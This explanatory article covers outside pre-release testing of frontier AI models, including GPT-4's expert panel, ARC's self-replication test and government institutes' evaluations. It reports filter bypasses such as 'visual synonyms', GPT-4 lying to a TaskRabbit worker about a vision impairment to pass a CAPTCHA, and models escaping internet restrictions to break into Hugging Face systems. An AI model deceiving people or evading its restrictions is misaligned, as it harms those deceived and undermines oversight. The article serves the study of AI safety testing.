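# Outside expert testing of frontier AI models before release

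## What outside testing before release involves

In outside testing before release, an AI developer lets people it does not employ examine a new model before the public can use it. Most of this testing is done on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, and whether its protections work. OpenAI has brought in independent evaluators since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

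A company's own staff also test its models, usually with more time, computing power and knowledge of the system than any outsider has. How much outsiders can add depends on when they start testing, what the company gives them and what it does with their results.

### From checkpoint to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. It saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and employees often start working with one long before public release. The developer's safeguards are this refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use it. At release, the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

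OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company prepared one recent model for release. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them. It ran alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within the limits set for it, and a bad result could block internal use. Staff then used the model under restrictions before OpenAI made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Outsiders helped search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals. Gray Swan, a security company, helped measure whether malicious instructions hidden in other people's content could hijack the model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and kept revising the card for weeks afterwards, in one case because it had misconfigured a health evaluation.

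Outsiders could in principle test a model at any of these points. Until recently, though, they often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a private evaluator that mainly studies deception by AI models, considers this too late, and an incident in July 2026 supports its view. OpenAI models got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during internal tests, so no test of a finished product could have prevented it. Apollo has proposed that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and reward signals used in training, and the developer's reaction to warning signs. The British government's testing body, AISI, has suggested testing at intervals across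 a model's life, including after release, when a company adds a tool such as web search or offers customers a way to retrain the model.

Testing early also has a drawback. The model may change before release, so an outside tester who examined it thoroughly may still be unable to vouch for the version people use. For example, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. However, AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to check that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

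### What the testers receive

A developer that says it gave outside experts access may have given them very little or a great deal. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into the model itself, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter its internals, such as the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer. Grey-box access is in between and might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The labels are not settled. Charnock and colleagues class seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) class it as grey-box in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

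Developers can still give black-box testers more than the public product. The most useful addition is often a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, however harmful. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done so. A helpful-only model removes most of that doubt.

Testers can interpret their results more easily when the company shares information about the model. It might tell them which dangerous topics it removed from the training data, which tools the released model will have, how its own evaluations came out, or how its filters work. If testers know that a filter misses a certain kind of request, they can concentrate on that weakness rather than risk spending their time rediscovering it.

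Time is perhaps the tightest constraint. The testing window runs from the testers' first access to the deadline for their findings. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. In July 2026, some testers reported getting days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several testers may also share one connection to the model, with a cap on the number of requests.

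Testers may not even get full use of their scheduled days. Brundage and colleagues list bugs that surface only after hours of testing, and model updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. When testing time is short, a reassuring result is much weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a tester who finds no dangerous ability in three days may simply have run out of time.

### Four kinds of work

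People often call all of this "red teaming", which hides some important differences.

Red teaming proper is an attempt to find a model's weaknesses by making it fail or cause harm. For example, a chemist might rewrite a forbidden question with the compound in an unusual notation to see whether the model still refuses. A scored evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and report how capable or dangerous it seems. A biologist might work through a laboratory project with it and rate the advice. A methodology review examines the developer's own tests rather than the model. Reviewers might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

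OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's outside assessments into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests a particular ability with its own methods and draws its own conclusions. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such evaluations covering long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. It gave testers early checkpoints and, where needed, access to the model's reasoning or to versions with fewer safeguards.

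OpenAI's example of a methodology review concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. Someone with bad intentions could retrain such a model, so OpenAI did this itself first to see how dangerous the result might become in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the largest companies could repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, published which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but reviewers who run no tests cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs them, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments*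 (2025).

For expert probing, OpenAI gave a panel of biology specialists a helpful-only model before it released ChatGPT Agent and, later, GPT-5. The specialists invented their own scenarios, worked through them from start to finish, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner close to competent work, which is hard to measure with a fixed set of questions. The scores are still opinions, because the specialists estimated how a novice would do and no novice attempted the work.

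OpenAI adds in a footnote that expert probing differs from red teaming, which stress-tests safeguards in detail and supplies data for building evaluations. The two provide different evidence, so a developer that reports only one gives an incomplete account of the risk. A virologist who gets excellent advice from a helpful-only model has shown what the model can do, but not whether the public version would give the same advice. If a red teamer fails to get past the public version's refusals, that is evidence about the safeguards, but the model may still have dangerous knowledge that another attacker could reach.

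### Who the testers are

In the simplest case, a company recruits individual experts, such as virologists, chemists or security specialists, gives them access to the model and collects their judgements. These experts know their fields well, but they usually have no test equipment of their own and are rarely in a position to publish their findings.

Private evaluators are organisations that test models as their regular work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo studies deception. SecureBio studies biological risks, and Irregular studies cybersecurity. These evaluators develop their methods over years and can compare one model with the next.

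Government institutes have technical staff and state backing. The two main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both known until 2025 as AI Safety Institutes. States also hold knowledge that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum singles out classified subjects as an area where a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise to test its own model.

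The field is small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI probably employs a few hundred full-time staff worldwide. They estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 people, METR had 21 to 50, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff.

None of these testers is independent in quite the way a food inspector is. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the result. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term "third party" for independent evaluators and calls those under contract to the developer "second parties". Most developers use "third party" for both. "Outside tester" is the safer term because it means only that the person works for someone other than the developer.

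### What a developer gains and what it risks

The most straightforward reason to invite outside testers is expertise, since a company that builds language models may not employ people who have handled dangerous viruses or attacked power grids. Outsiders are also less likely to share the assumptions that staff form over months of working on a model, or the pressure staff may be under to approve it by a certain date. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and that developers then fixed.

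The last reason is credibility. Customers, insurers and governments have little cause to take a company's word that its product is safe when the company profits from selling it. A favourable report from an outside tester is more credible, but how much more depends on whether the tester was free to write an unfavourable one.

Leaks are the obvious danger for the company. A helpful-only model given to a tester could assist a real attack, and a tester's knowledge of how to defeat a filter would be useful to attackers. Grey-box access can expose trade secrets, since a skilled analyst can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. Testing also takes staff time and can delay a launch, and the findings may embarrass the company or create legal trouble if they become public.

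Companies can reduce these risks with confidentiality agreements, supervised access and security checks, as other industries do. But the company usually also decides whether outside testing is worth it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

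### Where the findings go

Testers normally report their findings to the developer first. The developer may then retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who can use a feature, delay the release or do nothing. It publishes some of the results in the system card. Some testers also publish their own reports, which OpenAI reviews and approves beforehand when they cover its models. Brundage and colleagues found that many system cards mention outside testers only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind often refers to such testing without naming the testers.

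It is harder to tell whether findings change anything. To investigate this, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Of these findings, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change and attributing it to the finding.

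That figure measures only public acknowledgement, so a company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. The sample also includes academic research as well as tests that developers arranged. Still, the figure shows that an outsider can seldom trace a finding from the tester's report to a change in the product.

### Four senses of "standard"

Companies, officials and journalists sometimes call outside testing standard. "Standard" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

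Finding out how commonly developers use outside testers requires going through releases one by one to see who tested what. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. They found no known outside testing of Chinese models before release.

Outside testing before release can mean testing that developers have publicly promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected the relevant passages from company safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", so a company could keep any of these promises and still release a model with no outside testing.

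Governments may expect outside testing through a voluntary agreement or a code of practice. A developer who refuses may then face political pressure or closer scrutiny, but not necessarily a penalty. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI falls on the border between a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement. Companies choose whether to sign, but signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and complying with the code helps them show that they meet the EU's AI Act.

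Finally, the law may require outside testing, but its exact requirements matter. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that sets these requirements, which a company could do without giving any outsider access to its newest model before release.

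## GPT-4: the first large panel of outside experts

OpenAI tried outside testing before GPT-4. In February 2022 it invited 23 researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, according to a news article that the AI Incident Database republished. Testers found they could get sexual images past the filters with "visual synonyms", requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

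For a red-teaming study in 2022, Anthropic instead hired many crowdworkers, people who take short paid jobs online. It later released 38,961 of their attacks so that others could try them on their own models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowdworkers in such exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to one kind of harmful request because it worked quickly. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but few could judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work, so companies need specialists for that.

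### The panel

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 experts had helped by the time OpenAI released the model in March 2023, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI's case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* gives the number of recruits as 41, and neither document explains the difference.

The experts came mainly from fairness research, alignment research, content moderation, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI picked these fields partly because earlier language models had caused problems in them and partly because users were showing interest in them. It picked the experts for their research or professional experience and acknowledged that this skewed the panel. Members typically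 had ties to English-speaking Western countries and were likely to look for the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

Panel members tested several versions of the model. They struggled to get useful results from the base model, which had only learned to predict the next word of a text. They had more success with GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had few safeguards. It served much the same purpose as a helpful-only model does today. Later they tested precursors of the public version as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI began with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had the panel test those areas, revised the guess, and repeated the process with each new layer of safeguards.

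OpenAI called all of this red teaming, though much of the work was expert probing. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the label also covered stress tests and searches for unusual failures, and said it was looking for clearer terms to avoid giving false assurance.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, began its own tests in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists explored GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, in weekly rounds. None of them worked for OpenAI, but they were not disinterested, because their employer was building a product on GPT-4.

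### Five hundred to two thousand hours

Most of what is known about the panel's working conditions comes from *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article for which Madhumita Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen members. The experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour.

If the fifty people on the panel each worked 10 to 40 hours, OpenAI received 500 to 2,000 hours of testing, or roughly three months' to a year's work for one full-time employee. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $50,000 to $200,000. If the time had been split equally among the thirteen fields, each would have received 38 to 154 hours. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023 on biological risk alone, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

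A few dozen hours of testing per field can be enough to show that a problem exists, since a chemist needs only one dangerous answer to prove that the model can give it. Short engagements also let a company hear from people who would never apply for a job there. But experts who choose their own questions cannot measure how often a model fails, so OpenAI built separate automated tests to measure this for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice.

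If the panel reported no problem in an area, that was weak evidence that the model was safe there. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, so most of the continent's languages and politics probably went unexamined. OpenAI described the exercise as very useful for understanding a new model, but not as a comprehensive evaluation of its risks.

### What they found and what changed

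One of the testers, Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. Murgia reported that the model suggested a compound that could act as a nerve agent and found a place to make it.

OpenAI described a similar experiment in the system card that started from a harmless leukaemia drug. With tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking catalogues, GPT-4 found related compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

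White's account is hard to reconcile with the card's statement that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White may have succeeded because of the added tools, or OpenAI may have meant something more demanding than suggesting a molecule. OpenAI also pointed out that anyone trying to make a weapon would still need materials and equipment that are hard to get.

Other testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would most help people with no scientific training, because it gathered scattered public information and explained it simply. GPT-4 also gave vague or wrong answers, especially to requests for long sets of instructions. Of all the testing in the exercise, this comparison came closest to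 an experiment on how much the model adds to what an attacker already has. However, OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of testers or questions, so it is difficult to know how reliable the results are.

Cybersecurity contractors were less impressed with GPT-4, which could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. Once a tester supplied background on the target, it could draft convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious links.

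OpenAI used some of this work to train GPT-4. It added the testers' prompts to a collection of requests the model should refuse, which also included synthetic prompts and prompts from user traffic. Staff wrote a rubric for each kind of content, and a copy of GPT-4 used it to classify the model's replies into categories such as proper refusal, evasive refusal, harmful answer and safe answer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, GPT-4 scored higher for refusing the harmful requests and for answering similar but harmless ones.

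GPT-4-early would suggest websites for buying unlicensed guns, but the launch version declined. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had been surprised by how detailed the model's advice on attacking military systems was. She and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer over the months.

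It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the panel. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work and compares two different models. Murgia wrote that White's findings had allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear at release, but OpenAI called its protections limited and in some cases brittle. It also published an attack that still worked on the launch version. Anyone who could write the model's standing instructions could make it adopt a misogynist's views.

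Panel members noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In response, OpenAI changed its tests more than its model, adding evaluations of whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

### What the testers complained about

Many of the members Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had been rigorous. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company had done well at removing overt toxicity. Sap had tried to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, in part by posing as a religious person, but it kept resisting.

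Testers working outside the American mainstream were more critical. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi. It invented names, numbers and events more often in Farsi, and later versions still expressed stereotypes about marginalised groups. Gollo said the model sometimes talked like a prejudiced white person. Their complaints fit OpenAI's admission that it had designed and tested its protections mostly in English and from an American point of view.

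Several members worried about what would happen after launch. OpenAI had just introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel booking sites. OpenAI said it had tested them beforehand, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned that they could take humans "out of the loop". Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist crimes, argued that testing had to continue because systems behave differently in real use. She also called for a public register of incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* (2023) records that Aviv Ovadya, another member, concluded that red teaming alone was not enough. Ovadya also wanted companies to use a model like GPT-4 to build defences for the institutions it might harm.

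OpenAI did not follow all the outside advice it sought. Separately from the safety testing, it asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or publicising the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, without waiting the extra six months.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

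OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, early access to GPT-4 to investigate whether the model could copy itself to new computers, earn money to pay for them and keep running without human help. Few of the other experts were studying this danger. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, and under that name it published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study of the same abilities.

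In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes explained why the team had chosen to test for self-replication. She said most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide to use them, but a system that can spread and support itself has no such limit. ARC therefore treated self-replication as a threshold. A model that might plausibly replicate itself if nobody tried to stop it would need much closer scrutiny before anyone built a more powerful one.

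A chatbot on its own can only reply to messages, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC gave it tasks that a self-replicating system would probably need to perform. These included running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, making sensible plans and hiding its traces.

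The team gave the model a lot of help. GPT-4 had no reliable way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking where it instructed and describing the pages. Staff sometimes had the model propose several next steps and chose the best one, or corrected a fact it had invented to see whether it could then finish the task. Barnes said the team did this to estimate what a slightly better set-up could achieve. If the model failed even with this help, it was unlikely to succeed without it.

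In one test the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason aloud, reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and needed an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

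The exchange showed that the model could deceive a person in pursuit of a task, but this was one step of a much longer job that GPT-4 could not complete. For example, Barnes said it knew all the parts of a phishing campaign but described them as if writing a blog post to warn victims, and it tried to send the email before it had built the fake website. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

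ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the tasks), which might have removed some of its repeated mistakes. ARC also did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had seen.

OpenAI summarised the result by saying GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. In the same document, it said ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model. OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ARC called its testing so far insufficient. GPT-4's failures were basic enough that OpenAI's conclusion was probably right, but the same evidence would not have been enough to clear a stronger model.

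Barnes also argued that a laboratory should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one, because use inside the company could be almost as risky as public use. Apollo made much the same argument in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

### From one exercise to a method

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading laboratories committed at the White House to invest more in red teaming. On 19 September, OpenAI launched its Red Teaming Network (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). It wanted a standing pool of specialists it could call on at different stages of development, instead of assembling a new panel before every major release.

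OpenAI's (2023) call for applications listed more than two dozen fields, including chemistry, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other content). Applicants needed no experience with AI, and OpenAI gave weight to languages and countries that its earlier panel had largely missed. It paid members for each project, but some might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chose which members to invite to each test. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their work could stay confidential indefinitely, so the public would still depend largely on OpenAI to learn what they had found.

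The panel for GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak as well as read and write, was larger and better organised. More than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Ten people tried early checkpoints, then 30 tested a version with its first safeguards. Later candidates were tested by 65 people in each of the last two phases, and in the final phase the testers used the iPhone app, as a customer would. These figures add up to 170, so many testers presumably took part in more than one phase.

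Testers found a fault that a written test would have missed. On rare occasions, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its answers, which could be useful for fraud and would unsettle almost anyone. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few approved voices and built a separate classifier that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, though it also cut off some conversations in other languages unnecessarily. The connection between finding and fix is much clearer here than anywhere in the GPT-4 card. Casper and colleagues found in 2026 that such connections are rarely documented in public.

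OpenAI described its procedure in a November 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues. Staff first ask who might misuse the model and how, then choose testers accordingly. They prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

They then decide which version to give the testers. A model without safeguards is awkward to use, and a nearly finished one may still lack the monitoring that will operate after launch. Testing the public product gives the most realistic results, but the public is already using it by then.

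Testers also receive access to the model and instructions, which can be open-ended or limited to specified threats. An API lets them send many requests automatically, while a chat window shows them what users will see. OpenAI asks them to record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious it is, and why they think so.

In the last step, the company turns these records into tests it can repeat. Staff first decide whether an answer breaks an existing rule or requires a new one. With DALL-E 3, for example, testers found ways to produce sexual, self-harm and misleading images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A classifier checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely before it reached the image generator. In this way, a few hours of an expert's time could produce a test for later models.

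Such a test can become outdated, however, and it covers only the kinds of failure somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports a method for having models invent many attacks, with a reward for those unlike earlier ones. Automated attackers had tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that failed.

### The charge of "security theater"

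By late 2023, the term "red-teaming" had spread well beyond AI companies. In August, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time, and in October a US executive order on AI used the term eight times. In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises, including GPT-4's, and 104 research papers to see whether the term had an agreed meaning.

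Feffer and colleagues found little agreement on what red teams were looking for, who should be on them, what access they should have or what they should report. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases, and generally disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers but not what the experts had cost. Testers found problems in all six cases, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that a company's own staff might never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders might recommend it but had no power to enforce it. Developers could then use red teaming as a stamp of approval, assuring people that testing had happened without disclosing what it had found or fixed.

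They argued that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI verged on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. But in every case they studied, red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledged that companies might be doing more than they published.

The GPT-4 exercise supports both halves of that judgement. Testers' prompts went into training and some dangerous answers disappeared, so the exercise was more than show. Yet OpenAI had not announced in advance what result would delay the launch, and it went ahead while stating that the ARC test was incomplete. The fact that no developer held back a model is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the flaws may have been fixable or tolerable. Without a stated threshold, though, outsiders could not tell whether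 a company had made a sound decision or had never considered stopping.

Ahmad and colleagues argued that outside red teamers discover risks that nobody has built a test for, find ways around safeguards, bring knowledge the company lacks, and reduce the conflict of interest in a developer judging its own product. The ways found around DALL-E 2's filters and GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices are good evidence for the first two claims. The claim about conflict of interest is weaker when the company chooses the testers, pays them, binds them to secrecy, and writes the public account.

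The white paper also said that red teaming is no panacea, citing Feffer and colleagues, and thanked Feffer for advice. Besides leaks and later changes to the model, it listed several other limits. The work is expensive, and reading violent or hateful material for hours can harm testers. Early access may give some researchers or businesses an unfair head start over their competitors. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

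The two groups still differed on reporting. Feffer and colleagues wanted every developer to disclose at least the resources used, whether the exercise had met its goals, how the developer had responded to the findings, and what other tests it had run. Ahmad and colleagues described disclosure as optional and said it could take various forms. The GPT-4 card was fairly open about fields, versions and examples, but it omitted the experts' hours and pay, which a journalist later reported.

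Criticism of red teaming continued after the white paper. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether it worked, and recommended imitating real attacks on complete products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objected that testers still focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models. White's chemistry experiment had been an early example of the broader approach, because the danger came from combining GPT-4 with a literature search and a supplier's catalogue.

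Ahmad and colleagues conceded the critics' main point about power. They wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. GPT-4's testers had neither, and the Federation of American Scientists observed in 2023 that AI laboratories could mostly decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

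## Government institutes as testers, 2023 to 2026

Ahmad and colleagues wanted someone outside the company to set the thresholds for red teaming, and a government is an obvious candidate. When their white paper appeared in November 2024, Britain and the United States already had public bodies testing unreleased models, but neither body had the power to stop a release. In 2026 the American government found other ways to hold a model back.

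### The British and American institutes

Britain set up the first government institute for testing AI models, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, the year it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced an American institute that November, and it began to take shape in February 2024. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser there, described its early months in the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). One of the first recruits was Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for self-replication. The American institute was to write guidelines, do research and test models before release.

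Knight favored giving this work to a government mainly because a government can afford the computing power for thorough tests, which few independent researchers can. She also pointed out that governments had done much of the research behind earlier technologies such as nuclear power, whereas private companies were now developing AI, so officials needed to work more closely with them. But the institutes were scientific offices, and of the ten such bodies Knight counted worldwide in 2025, only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator.

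The British institute, UK AISI, tested unreleased models before its American counterpart, US AISI, did. It examined a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model came out in June 2024, and shared its results with US AISI. Two months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed US AISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They were the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. US AISI would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI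 and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, UK AISI in February and US AISI, now CAISI, by June. Shortly before the US change, Knight reported seeing no change in the work itself. US AISI had focused from the start on national security, which meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could help build other models.

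### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. NIST summarises the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes measured both models' skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards.

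The institutes ran separate tests and compared methods and findings. Staff first tried the model on a set of practice tasks, read its attempts, and corrected any prompts or software that were limiting its performance. Then they ran the full set of tasks. In many tests the model worked as an agent. A program sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed a command, the program ran it in an isolated computer environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or reached its step limit.

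The institutes gave older models the same tasks for comparison. The table shows each model's score, with the best comparison score in brackets. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for the tasks on improving machine-learning models, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
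| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

o1's clearest advance was on the 40 public hacking challenges. In each one, the model had up to 100 messages to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. US AISI gave it ten attempts per challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. This is a reasonable measure for hacking because attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked and retry if it hasn't. o1 succeeded in 35% of individual attempts on average, compared with 30% for the best comparison model.

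With 40 challenges, o1's lead of ten percentage points amounts to four challenges, and the standard error on its score is about eight points. But o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved, so its lead was probably not just luck.

UK AISI's hacking scores are harder to interpret. NIST's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 36%, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, the figure in the table. The comparison models' scores also changed. No model scored above 36% on these tasks in the Sonnet exercise, but when UK AISI compared o1 with the same four models soon afterwards, apparently on the same tasks, the best of those four scored 46%. UK AISI had probably changed its set-up or scoring, and a ten-point change is as large as most of the differences in the table.

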